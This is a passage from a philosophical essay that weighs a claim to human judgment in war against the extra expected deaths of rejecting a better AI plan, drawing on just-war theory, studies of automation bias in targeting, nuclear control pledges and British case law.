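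In Case A the two responsibilities do not conflict, because citizens share in ruling just as much if the general they empowered uses the AI's plan. People who entrusted their savings to someone would want her to keep control of the account, but they would not want her to reject a much better investment adviser so that she could keep choosing the shares herself. So the trust reply explains why the general should have the power to decide, but not why he should choose the staff's plan.

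In Case B, by contrast, the charge fails at step 2. A conscript may have a 2 per cent chance of dying if the country fights and almost none if it settles. A farmer in the province who is too old to fight faces certain foreign rule if the country settles. Rüger calls such choices competitive ex ante, because every option worsens somebody's prospects. Applying Frick's approach would mean finding the strongest individual complaint, which requires deciding whether certain foreign rule is worse than a 2 per cent risk of death. The citizens disagree about that. A vote gives the conscript and the farmer an equal say in the answer, and neither has reason to think that only the prime minister gains from it.

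### Leaders who use the power for themselves

A trustee has to use her power for the people she holds it for, and the law can be strict about this. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case from 1726, a man held the lease of a market in trust for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him give it up, even though the child could not have had it anyway. The judge thought that if trustees could profit in this way, few would try hard to renew a lease for a child.

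Suppose the prime minister in Case A orders the staff's plan because she does not want a machine to get the credit for the victory a month before an election. She cannot answer the charge by saying that she holds her power in trust for the citizens, because she is using it for herself. The soldiers are right to say that 100 of them are expected to die for her career, and the citizens can also complain that she has misused their power.

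A minister who avoids needless deaths because voters would punish her for them is doing what elections are supposed to make her do, so wanting to win an election is not always a conflict of interest. A better test for a conflict is whether she could tell the voters her reason and still expect their support. Kant proposed a similar test in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, holding that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if it would fail if made public. The prime minister in Case A would not want to announce her reason to the soldiers' families.

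Richard Nixon's tapes contain a harder example. On 3 August 1972, three months before the presidential election, he told his adviser Henry Kissinger that winning it was terribly important, and they discussed whether American foreign policy could survive if North Vietnam took over the South a year or two after a settlement. Historians disagree about how much the election affected the timing of the peace. Nixon also had other reasons for what he did, as leaders nearly always do, so outsiders find it difficult to tell whether a leader has abused the trust.

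Prestige can be a public aim as well as a private one. In March 1965 John McNaughton, an American assistant secretary of defence, wrote a memorandum weighting his country's aims in Vietnam: 70 per cent to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent to keep South Vietnam out of Chinese hands and 10 per cent to give its people a better and freer life. Voters might agree that it is worth fighting so that allies can rely on their country. But they cannot agree to an aim their leaders hide from them, and McNaughton's percentages became public only when newspapers published the Pentagon Papers in 1971.

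The reply also fails if nobody can take the power back. A dictator cannot say that he holds his people's share in ruling in trust, because they cannot remove him. If he rejects the AI's settlement in Case B to save face, the charge applies to him. A legislature can also hold a leader to the trust without an election. In May 1940, when Britain had not held a general election since 1935, the House of Commons turned on Neville Chamberlain over the failed Norwegian campaign, and he resigned within days. An elected president in his last term, with a legislature that will not challenge him, may be less answerable than Chamberlain was.

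Replacing the leader's decision with the AI's would not necessarily solve the problem, because the leader may control the AI. In Case B, a president who wanted a war before an election could have someone raise the value assigned to the province until the AI recommended fighting, and then tell the conscripts that the decision was not his.

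## How many expected lives the claim could outweigh

A president who has the AI reset until it recommends his war is risking other people's lives for his own ends. But most people think a nation may openly choose to lose many lives rather than be ruled by someone else. In October 1939 Stalin demanded territory from Finland. The Finns refused, and about 26,000 of their soldiers died in the war that followed. They ceded more land than he had first demanded, but few people today think they were wrong to fight.

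Nearly everyone accepts that a country may lose thousands of lives to keep out a foreign ruler, even if surrendering would save more. A defender of human judgment could argue that it may perhaps also lose some lives to keep a machine from deciding in its place.

### What people will pay for independence

Most people regard wars in defence of their own political community as the model of a just war, according to *The Morality of Defensive War* (Law and Religion Forum, 2014), a notice of a book of essays edited by the philosophers Cécile Fabre and Seth Lazar. This conviction does not seem to depend on winning. *Against the Odds* (Blog of the APA, 2024), written with Ukraine in mind, treats as a puzzle why an invaded country may fight for its independence whatever its chances.

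For *At Any Cost*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2023) surveyed 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022 and found that they did not trade their country's autonomy or territory for fewer deaths or a lower risk of a nuclear strike. The same researchers repeated the experiment with 2,580 people in the winter of 2024–25 (*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, 2026). Respondents chose between pairs of strategies that varied at random in who would govern Ukraine, how much territory it would give up, how many people would die and how likely a nuclear strike was. In the harsher version, between 40,000 and 160,000 soldiers would die over the next year, and the risk of a nuclear strike was as high as 45 per cent.

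When only one strategy in a pair would leave a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv, 76 or 77 per cent of respondents rejected it, depending on the version, compared with 79 per cent in 2022. Respondents were less firm about land. With a Russian-controlled government ruled out, 65 per cent insisted on keeping all of Ukraine's territory, down from 72 per cent in 2022. When both strategies would lead to the same political and territorial result, respondents tried to reduce deaths.

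That pattern fits the two invented cases quite well. In Case A both plans relieve the city, so they can be compared only by death toll. Case B is about a province, which matters a great deal to people, but apparently less than who governs the country.

### An invasion that kills nobody

In *War and Self-Defense* (2002), the philosopher David Rodin challenged the right of national defence with the idea of a bloodless invasion, in which a foreign army takes over a country and hurts nobody unless somebody resists. In ordinary life a person may kill to avoid being murdered, maimed or enslaved, but not to keep a wallet. Rodin counted a citizen's interest in his country's independence among the lesser interests that, like keeping a wallet, do not justify killing. If a defensive war is only many people defending themselves and one another, they may not kill to stop a bloodless invasion.

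Many invaders would prefer to get what they want without bloodshed. In *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?*, McMahan calls it "lesser aggression" when attackers want land, resources or political control and use violence only to overcome resistance. He cites Saki's novel *When William Came*, written just before the First World War, in which Germany has conquered Britain. The only difference McMahan finds is that the Kaiser now sits in the Royal Box at the opera. The enemy in Case B is a lesser aggressor if it wants only the province, since almost nobody has to die if the country gives it up.

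In *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*, his own essay in the collection, Lazar asks what the people in the conquered territory would lose. Losing the vote would be worse than a change of flag, but he doubts that keeping it is worth killing innocent people. Suppose that a blameless woman has an accident outside a man's house on election day and blocks his way to the polling station. He may not harm her in order to vote, even if this happens at every election. Since every real war kills innocent people, Lazar concludes that the ordinary rules of self-defence cannot justify a war against an invader who threatens only political interests.

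That leaves a choice between giving up the right to fight such wars and finding some other value that justifies them. Rodin gives up the right, while Lazar is more inclined to look for another value, perhaps in the political community itself, though he thinks anyone who wants to judge war by the rules of private life should follow Rodin.

Lazar rejects adding up the small political interests of millions of citizens. If India and Pakistan fought over a disputed territory, India, with 1.2 billion people, could then justify killing more of the other side's people than Pakistan could, with 0.2 billion.

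Rodin doubts that the community can supply the missing value either. In *The Myth of National Self-Defence*, his essay in the collection, he compares the state with Cadbury, the British chocolate maker. Cadbury had been independent since 1824, had built a model village for its workers on Quaker principles, and had intensely loyal staff. When Kraft took it over in 2010, many people were upset, but nobody proposed to defend it with guns. Rodin thinks democracy doesn't make the difference either, because nobody would fight for the John Lewis Partnership, a British retailer that its employees own and govern.

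A fairly good answer to this is that an employee who dislikes the new owners can resign, whereas the new rulers of a province can tax, imprison and conscript its people. Rodin grants that the state has unique powers, but he replies that people's jobs are closer to their daily lives, and that the difference cannot justify unlimited killing to defend the state and none to defend the firm. He is right that it cannot justify unlimited killing, but it could still justify some loss of life, which is all that a defender of national defence needs.

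His other argument concerns deaths on the defenders' own side, which philosophers have mostly neglected. In his example, an armed man moves into your house, eats your food and makes your family work for him. He will not hurt anyone unless you resist. You could drive him out, but one of your children would probably die. Rodin suspects most people would think it wrong to resist until the man was likely to kill someone anyway. The intruder would be the killer, which counts for something, but parents owe their children special care. Rodin thinks states similarly owe care to their own people, and that fighting a political aggressor often harms the people the war is supposed to protect.

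Citizens, unlike small children, can agree to take the risk. Rodin replies that nobody knows who has agreed, and that a father's duty of care comes partly from love, so his son cannot cancel it just by agreeing. The point about love seems to apply much less to a cabinet, which does not love its conscripts. If adults have really agreed to the danger, it is hard to see what duty still forbids the cabinet to fight. But the conscript in Case B has not agreed, and Rodin's argument is strongest for him.

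Another common reason to resist is that an aggressor who gets what he wants will come back for more. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Stalin's demands in the autumn of 1939 and let his troops in, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next summer. Rodin finds little evidence that fighting back deters aggression in general. When criminal punishment deters, it does so because an impartial authority applies it consistently, whereas only strong countries can punish an invader. Resistance may also send the aggressor to a weaker neighbour. Still, Finns in 1940 had some reason to think that the Baltic states had made a worse choice than Finland, which had fought.

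### From a foreign ruler to a machine

Someone who thinks the Finns were entitled to fight will probably think that the country in Case B may fight for its province, even though war would cause 1,800 more expected deaths than the settlement. But those deaths would be for the sake of the province, and there would be just as many if the AI had recommended the war because its users valued the province at 2,500 lives. National defence shows that people may risk lives to avoid foreign rule, but a defender of human judgment must also show that they may risk lives to make the decision themselves.

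Suppose a country's friendly neighbour has a wiser cabinet and offers to take over all the country's decisions about war and peace. The neighbour's record suggests that it would lose fewer of the country's people than their own leaders do. Most people would refuse the offer, even if they knew that some people would die as a result. If they may turn down the neighbour, they may plausibly turn down the AI in Case B.

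A foreign cabinet answers to its own voters, and the people it decides for cannot dismiss it. Parliament, by contrast, can take back a mandate it has given to an AI, as long as the mandate is revocable in practice as well as in law. If it is not, the AI is much more like Stalin or the foreign cabinet.

Invading a country also wrongs it, while offering it a good planner does not. Lazar sees considerable promise in the argument that countries must be free to resist even bloodless invasions, because otherwise such invasions would spread and no country could rely on its borders. This argument does not apply to AI advice, because refusing the advice deters no one and accepting it does not encourage other AIs to demand territory.

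The comparison with a people's independence hardly applies to Case A, which concerns a single operation. The country governs itself to the same degree whichever route its army takes into the city. The staff who lose the job of planning are more like Cadbury. They may have a proud institution with its own traditions, and its loss may be sad, but that doesn't justify losing 100 soldiers.

The general could not excuse himself by saying that the enemy will have killed them, either. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), Thomas Hurka discusses how far another person's wrongful choice reduces one's own responsibility for the deaths that follow. He cannot settle how large the reduction should be, but he denies that it is always total, because then no war with a just cause could be disproportionate. By the same reasoning, if the enemy bore all the responsibility, no general could be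 at fault for a wasteful plan.

A defender might say that if the army uses the AI for every battle over twenty years and forgets how to fight without it, the country will have lost some of its independence. That is a reason to keep the ability to plan without the AI, but keeping it does not require using the deadlier plan in a real battle.

Readers persuaded by Rodin cannot use the comparison with national defence to judge how many lives the claim outweighs. If 1,800 lives are too many to lose to keep out a foreign government, they are surely too many to lose to keep out a machine that parliament can switch off. These readers may still believe in a claim to human judgment on grounds of accountability or respect. McMahan holds that war against lesser aggression is only sometimes permissible, so on his view how far the comparison supports the claim depends on what the invader would do. A reader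 who thinks that nations may nearly always defend themselves can still reject the claim, since the AI differs from an invader in the ways just described.

### Absolute claims, thresholds and weights

Defenders who accept the comparison still have to say how many lives the claim can outweigh. An absolute claim outweighs any number. A claim with a threshold prevails until expected deaths reach a certain number. A weighted claim is worth a certain number of lives, and every expected death counts against it.

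The table shows what each version requires when a human decision leads to 1, 100 or 10,000 more expected deaths than the AI's. The threshold of 150 deaths and the weight of 20 lives are invented.

| Extra expected deaths | Absolute claim | Threshold of 150 deaths | Weight of 20 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human decision | Human decision | Human decision |
| 100 | Human decision | Human decision | AI's decision |
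| 10,000 | Human decision | AI's decision | AI's decision |

One extra expected death among the 10,000 soldiers in Case A raises each soldier's risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. That is roughly an American's annual risk of dying on the roads, and many soldiers might accept it to have human planners. With 100 extra deaths, the difference between the staff's plan and the AI's, each soldier's risk rises by 1 in 100. The 10,000 extra deaths in the last row are more than Case A's whole army could suffer, so they could occur only in a much larger war.

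An absolute claim is very hard to believe in the last row, but governments have given their own survival something close to absolute weight. Rodin notes that both Cold War superpowers declared themselves ready to fight a nuclear war, which would have destroyed them both, rather than lose their sovereignty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. Rodin thinks such practices give sovereignty "virtually infinite" value. Anyone who finds these practices monstrous has a good reason not to model the claim to human judgment on them.

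The more usual view of national defence has something like a threshold. Hurka describes the traditional opinion that resisting aggression is almost always proportionate unless the consequences would be catastrophic. His example of the exception is the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. If NATO had resisted the invasion knowing that nuclear war would result, hardly anyone would say that NATO had acted permissibly.

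A threshold may seem arbitrary because a single death can decide whether a human plan is required or forbidden. If the threshold is 150 extra deaths, a human plan with 149 is required and one with 151 is forbidden. Defenders can reply that the line is blurred, like the one between a hill and a mountain, and that a blurred line can still separate clear cases.

A more serious problem with a threshold is that the answer depends on how one groups the decisions. Suppose an army expects twelve battles like Case A. If it considers them one at a time, the human plan leads to 100 more expected deaths in each, which is below the threshold, so the army uses the human plan every time and can expect to lose 1,200 more soldiers. If it considers the whole campaign at once, 1,200 is far above the threshold, and it uses the AI throughout. With a weight of 20 lives per battle, the army compares 20 with 100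 or 240 with 1,200 and chooses the AI either way. A defender of the threshold might object that twelve human decisions deserve a higher threshold than one. But that means adding the claims together, which turns the threshold into a weight.

Giving the claim a weight avoids these problems, but its defenders have to say how large the weight is. In Case A they could ask the soldiers. If each would accept at most an extra 0.2 percentage points of risk to have human planners, the claim is worth 0.002 × 10,000 = 20 expected lives. This is the ex ante test that Frick applies to vaccines, since it relies on what each soldier would accept before he knows his fate. By this test, the extra expected deaths under the staff's plan are five times what the claim could outweigh.

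The number for Case B should be higher, since a decision about whether to go to war matters more than the choice of a route. But it doesn't have to be as high as 1,800, because the country gets the province in return. A citizen who values the province at 500 lives sees a vote for war as a net loss of 1,800 − 500 = 1,300 lives. He must either think the people's right to decide is worth at least 1,300 lives or wish that the AI had decided. A citizen who values the province at 2,500 lives sees no net loss.

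The danger of the 1,300 deaths falls mainly on the conscripts, who may each face a risk of 2 in 100. If the risk were spread evenly over a country of twenty million adults, it would be about 1 in 15,000 each, which might seem tolerable for the sake of governing themselves.

If the weight of the claim is the sum of every citizen's share in the decision, a country with ten times as many people may lose ten times as many lives to honour it. Lazar's objection about India and Pakistan has less force here, because he is concerned with how many foreigners a country may kill. It would be absurd if a large population allowed a country to kill more foreigners. It is less absurd for a larger country to accept more deaths among its own people, since ten times as many citizens would share the risk.

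### When the AI may not be better

Case A assumes that the AI's plan really does have 300 expected deaths. A real general would have only some degree of confidence in that. Suppose the AI's advantage is real with probability *p*. If it is real, following the AI saves 100 lives compared with the staff's plan. If it is not, perhaps because the enemy has corrupted the data, following the AI costs 250 more lives. The average number of lives saved is

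100*p* − 250(1 − *p*) = 350*p* − 250.

The AI's plan has fewer expected deaths than the staff's only if *p* is greater than 250/350, or about 71 per cent. At 60 per cent, it has 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 650 = 440 expected deaths, 40 more than the staff's. At 80 per cent, it has 370, which is 30 fewer.

A general who is more likely than not to be right about the AI can therefore still be wrong to follow it, because the loss if he is mistaken is two and a half times the gain if he is right. If he counted each of the 250 deaths twice to guard against disasters, he would need to be more than 83 per cent sure.

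He can become surer by testing the AI against his staff in exercises. Suppose he starts out 50 per cent confident that its advantage is real, and that it would win an exercise 80 per cent of the time if so but only 40 per cent of the time if not. A win is then twice as likely if the advantage is real, so one win raises his confidence to 67 per cent and a second to 80 per cent, which is enough. A loss in a third exercise would lower it to 57 per cent, and he should go back to relying on his staff. This assumes that the exercises resemble real battles, which is often the weakest point of the evidence.

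This reasoning does not depend on the AI being a machine. If a foreign general with a brilliant but doubtful reputation offered a plan with the same odds, the army should follow it above 71 per cent and reject it below. A soldier who objects to the AI's plan at 60 per cent but accepts it at 80 per cent wants the plan that is more likely to bring him home. If he had a claim to human judgment, he would have it at 60 per cent, when the staff's plan gives him the better chance of survival, and also at 100 per cent, when the AI's plan does.

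The claim has to enter the calculation separately. If it is worth 20 lives, the general should follow the AI only if doing so saves more than 20 lives on average, which requires *p* to be above 270/350, or about 77 per cent. If it is worth 100 lives, even certainty about the AI would only make the two options equal.

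## What kinds of human decision would satisfy the claim

A claim worth 20 expected lives is too weak to justify the staff's plan in Case A, which adds 100 deaths. But a general can still decide something without having his own officers draw up the plan. He might choose between plans, set limits for the machine or keep a veto over its proposals. Some of these arrangements add no deaths, though they may leave him with very little to decide.

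### Five arrangements

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. A general, for example, compares the AI's plan with the staff's, asks why one of them uses the northern bridge, and gives an order. He can explain the choice to a dead soldier's mother because he made it, and his authority comes from a government that the soldiers could vote for. This arrangement leads to more deaths only when he rejects the better plan.

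A government could instead set the goals and the acceptable losses and leave the planning to the system. It might order the army to relieve the city within two weeks with no more than 350 expected deaths. Elected people would still choose the ends, but more than one plan might meet the limit. Suppose, unlike in Case A, that one plan has 300 expected deaths, another has 345 but arrives five days sooner, and hunger is killing 20 inhabitants a day. The faster plan is expected to lose 45 more soldiers and save 100 inhabitants. Unless the government has said how to weigh soldiers' lives against inhabitants' lives, or asked the system to refer such choices back to it, the engineers' settings will determine which plan is chosen.

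Limits can also go out of date. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have spared many targets because they could not find or reach them all. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives the example of a human process that finds a hundred lawful targets a year and an AI that finds fifty a day. With the AI, restraint that depended on slowness would disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. He and Yuval Shany, a law professor, suggest presuming a machine-assisted strike illegal if the expected harm to civilians exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the danger he describes is theoretical and not yet supported by evidence.

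A third possibility is that the AI's plan stands unless a human overrides it and publishes his reasons. This suits defence against missiles, where there may be no time for a longer decision. In Case A, a general who used his override one time in fifty would add two expected deaths per battle. Publishing his reasons before the attack would help the enemy, so he would have to give them to a parliamentary committee and release them later. Deeks (2025) warns in *The Double Black Box* that secrecy already hides national security decisions from the public and that AI systems make the problem worse because they are hard to understand. The rule would not be much use if a government could postpone publication indefinitely.

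The legislature could also give the AI a revocable mandate, which by Kant's standard could cover the conduct of a war but not the start of one. Finally, the AI could decide and an official could answer for its decision, which Sienknecht calls proxy responsibility. The official can explain how she tested the system and why she left it running, but she cannot give a reason for the decision about the northern bridge unless the system provides one she can check.

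| Arrangement | Democratic authorization | Accountability | Respect for persons | Extra expected deaths in Case A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides after AI advice | Satisfied | Satisfied if he can explain his choice | Mostly satisfied | 0 if he takes the better plan, 20 if he overrules it one time in five |
| Humans set goals and acceptable losses, the AI plans | Satisfied if they also settle the trade-offs | Satisfied for the goals, less so for the plan | Partly satisfied | 0, unless a limit rules out the best plan |
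| The AI's plan stands unless a human overrides it with published reasons | Satisfied if the law provides for it | Satisfied for overrides, barely for plans left to stand | Partly satisfied | 2 if he overrides it one time in fifty |
| The legislature gives the AI a revocable mandate | Satisfied for the conduct of war, doubtful for its start | Legislators answer for the mandate only | Barely satisfied | 0 |
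| An official answers for what the AI decides | Not satisfied without a mandate from the legislature | Satisfied for supervision | Barely satisfied | 0 |

The entries in the respect column depend on which argument from respect one accepts. A reader who objects only to unchecked power should be fairly content with the override, but one who thinks that only someone who knows what death is may send soldiers to die will want a person to make each decision.

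An army can combine the arrangements. Parliament could authorize the system, the general could decide after reading its plan, and an official could be accountable for maintaining it. In Case A this need not cause any additional deaths, but it is worth doing only if the general really decides.

### How a decision becomes nominal

A fair test of whether a person really decides is whether he would have rejected a bad recommendation from the machine. If he would have approved that too, his approval is nominal.

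Automation bias is the usual explanation for why a reviewer defers to a machine. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, describe how it might affect an officer who reviews targets. The machine's list is in front of him, while he has to think up any alternative himself. Seeing the recommendation also pulls his own view toward it. And he has a career reason to agree, because he takes the blame if he wrongly overrides the machine but can blame the AI if he accepts a harmful recommendation. Requiring written reasons only for overrides would make this worse, so an army should probably require them for acceptances too.

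*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the most realistic test so far of whether military personnel defer to machines. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross replicated the interface and functions of a real system that supports targeting decisions, then tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

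Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. An experiment can hardly reproduce months of habit, or a superior who counts approvals. Distrust of machines is also not the same as good judgment. An officer who marks a recommendation down because a machine made it is reacting to its source, as is one who approves it for the same reason. In Case A, that kind of distrust would lead a general to reject the better plan. Encouragingly, officers judged more thoughtfully when they could see more of the basis for a recommendation. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, noted from the study's tables that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, which is also human judgment, but not the kind that anyone would claim as a right.

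Even a sceptical officer may have too little time to exercise judgment. Amoroso and colleagues discuss reports by the magazines +972 and Local Call, based on anonymous sources, about the Israeli army's targeting in Gaza. According to these sources, automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli army disputes such accounts and says that its analysts examine targets independently.

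A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target gets through 100 in 33 minutes. Spending half an hour on each would take 50 hours, a day's work for six or seven officers, and an army at war could presumably find that many. Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced shortage of time, because commanders create it by making people keep pace with the machine. According to the same reports, Lavender was wrong about one target in ten, and checking only the target's sex would miss nearly all of these errors.

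The pace has not slowed since. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that American forces, with the help of AI, struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran. That is one every 86 seconds on average, but many people must have been working at once, and they may have approved some of the targets days before.

Sometimes the shortage of time is inherent. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that detecting launches sooner would give leaders longer to think, because leaders would have to spend the extra minutes checking whether the alarm was real. Suppose the system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, while a real attack comes on one day in 100,000. Ten of every eleven alarms would then be false, so leaders could not skip the check.

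To check a system's output, a person also needs grounds for judging it that don't come from the system itself. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers indicated that five American missiles had been launched. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five.

A general who relies on AI for everything may have no independent reason to accept its plan. According to the US Army War College, AI-enabled command systems do much of the sorting of data, spotting of anomalies and suggesting of explanations, leaving people to interpret the result. The general then judges the plan against a picture of the situation that AI also produced. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the more creative an AI's strategies become, the harder they are to understand, so commanders could end up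 carrying out brilliant plans they cannot understand.

People seem to depend less on AI when they can see for themselves. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which participants were confident enough in their own perception that AI inputs made no detectable difference to their choices. A lieutenant at the bridge can look at it, but her general, many miles away, may see it only on a screen.

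### Keeping the decision real

The 300 expected deaths in Case A include the AI's rare blunders, so a good check could save lives. Suppose that one plan in a hundred contains a hidden fault that raises expected deaths from 290 to 1,290. The average is 0.99 × 290 + 0.01 × 1,290 = 300. If the general rejects the AI's plan, he uses the staff's plan, which has 400 expected deaths. Rejecting a faulty plan therefore saves 890 lives, and rejecting a sound one leads to 110 more deaths. If he catches half of the faulty plans, he saves an average of about 4.5 lives per battle. His checks then save lives overall if he rejects fewer than about one in 25 sound plans.

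An army would need to know how often an officer approves an AI's bad plans and how often he rejects its sound ones. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes drills in which organisers deliberately make an AI give wrong answers and watch whether its users notice. In its military example, operators use an AI to look for hostile activity, and the planted errors range from slightly overstating a harmless signal to mistakes that could be lethal. The operators are supposed to catch them by comparing the AI's conclusions with other data, perhaps using a checklist. Planting errors in a real battle would be reckless, so the army would have to run such drills in exercises, where officers may be more alert than usual. It should include sound plans too, because otherwise an officer could do well by rejecting everything.

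Amoroso and colleagues recommend designing systems around the people who use them, dividing responsibility clearly within the command, and training officers to resist automation bias. They want a treaty to require all this or, failing that, national doctrine and military manuals. Training alone would do little for a reviewer who has only 20 seconds. His superiors would also have to give him more time.

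Decisions to go to war call for safeguards closer to the cabinet. Sienknecht's AI oversight body could hear the cabinet's questions and tell ministers when they are asking more of the system than it can deliver. Erskine and Miller report that Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo also recommends institutional changes, out of concern that leaders who rely on AI will defer to it and lose their own skills. Either proposal could reproduce the problem it is meant to prevent. An oversight body that met twice a year, or whose members owed their jobs to the prime minister, would probably approve whatever she wanted. The body would need some members she could not dismiss and the power to suspend the system.

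The people who install the system matter as much as those who oversee it. Müller and colleagues recall that in the Second World War Japanese forces trusted their codes too much and used them carelessly, for example by reusing codewords. This helped the Americans discover the plan to attack Midway and, a year later, find and shoot down Admiral Yamamoto's aircraft. Better instruction might have prevented both. Similarly, a cabinet that does not know what an AI's "70 per cent" means has a good instrument but does not know how to use it.

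None of these safeguards requires using the staff's plan. They take money and officers' time, and in a fast-moving battle the delay may cause deaths. If each hour of delay added five deaths, a general who spent four hours studying the AI's plan would add 20, which equals the earlier estimate of what the claim is worth.

### What governments have promised one another

Governments have already promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its 2024 nuclear planning guidance, the United States repeated a pledge to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using them. Erskine and Miller trace the wording to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly made a similar pledge that year at a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding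 *Blueprint for Action* in Seoul that also called for human control of these decisions. President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The agreement between Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons does not create a duty to the people at risk. If it did, those people could complain when a government broke it. But if the United States secretly automated its arsenal, China could protest that it had been misled, while a resident of Chicago or Shanghai would have no standing under the agreement. Its purpose is to prevent an accidental war. The people of both countries benefit from that, as they do from well-maintained missile silos, but neither government has promised them anything.

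A decision by one person also satisfies the American pledge. The president alone can order a nuclear attack, with no vote in Congress and perhaps a few minutes to think, whereas Kant held that citizens must consent to war through their representatives. The pledge applies "in all cases", even if a machine proved less likely than a president to start a war by mistake. Perhaps its drafters thought that people are owed a human decision even then, but more probably they did not expect such a machine.

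Nuclear-armed governments have been less willing to accept rules from others. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control, and the United States and Russia voted against it. The more modest Resolution 79/239, adopted a year earlier, asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, and his report followed in June 2025. Erskine and Miller think this wider focus is a promising start, because negotiators have rarely discussed AI in decisions to go to war. The nuclear promises do not cover decisions to start conventional wars. In February 2026 a joint American and Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* notes that the strike reportedly relied on detailed intelligence and real-time analysis of his location.

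Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. As of October 2026, they have not produced a binding agreement. Drafts from the expert group have called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over weapons that select and attack targets. The group's current mandate is to formulate elements of an instrument, and it reports to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. In 2025, the United States and Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution urging it to finish.

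Even a successful treaty would not help the soldiers in Case A, because the AI there attacks nobody. It would also leave out most of the AI that armies now use. *Testing the Limits* (Dorsey 2026) criticises AI companies for drawing their red lines around fully autonomous weapons, which diverts attention from the tools they are helping to build for finding and ranking targets. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo 2025) questions the assumption that such tools assist human decisions without influencing them.

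The law of war comes closer to protecting particular people. The ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes this law, holds that humans must make the legal determinations, such as whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians, and that they remain responsible whatever computer they use. The rule on excessive harm protects the inhabitants of the besieged city, so it is natural to say that the attacker owes them this judgment. But the ICRC's position is about lawfulness, and it gives the attacker's own soldiers no claim to human judgment, since a general who loses 100 of them unnecessarily has not broken the rule.

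### Votes before wars

Rules that require a vote before a war look more like a duty to citizens. Under the US War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and normally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad. Britain has only a convention that the House of Commons should debate military action first. In 2013 the Commons voted by 285 to 272 against striking Syria, and the government did not strike. In 2018 Theresa May's government struck Syria without a vote.

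These rules divide power between a government and a legislature, and the legislature is usually the one entitled to object. Captain Nathan Smith, an American officer, tested this in 2016 while serving in Kuwait in the campaign against Islamic State. He supported the war but asked a federal court to declare it illegal because Congress had not authorized it. He objected to the procedure and not to the danger or the cause, which is almost exactly the complaint a defender of democratic authorization would make. The judge dismissed the case, partly because she found that he had suffered no injury that would entitle him to sue.

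In 2011, the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, partly because American forces faced little risk. This reading makes the need for a vote in Congress depend on danger to soldiers, which suggests that Congress votes for their sake. It also means that a president might be able to go to war with drones, on an AI's advice, without a debate or vote in Congress, however many foreigners the drones killed.

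### The mothers who wanted an inquiry

In *R (Gentle) v Prime Minister* (2008), Britain's highest court considered whether a state owes its soldiers a proper decision about war. A roadside bomb in Basra had killed Rose Gentle's 19-year-old son, Gordon, in 2004. Beverley Clarke's son David had died in 2003, when one British tank fired on another. The mothers wanted an independent inquiry into how the government had concluded that the invasion of Iraq was lawful. On 7 March 2003, the attorney general had given the prime minister a long opinion that expressed doubts about its legality, and ten days later he had issued a short, confident public statement.

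They relied on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and requires states to investigate some deaths. Their lawyers argued that a state must take reasonable steps to make sure a war is legal before sending soldiers to risk their lives in it, and must hold an inquiry if it may have failed to do so. Nine judges of the House of Lords unanimously rejected the first duty, on which the second depended.

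Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, thought that the legality of a war does not directly affect how dangerous it is for the soldiers who fight it. A surprise attack, such as the one on Pearl Harbor, may be flagrantly illegal and also safer for the attackers. He also noted that no court had ever applied Article 2 to the process of deciding to go to war, despite many opportunities since the 1950s. Lady Hale wrote that she would have wanted what the mothers wanted if her own child had died in this way, but she could not find the duty in the Convention.

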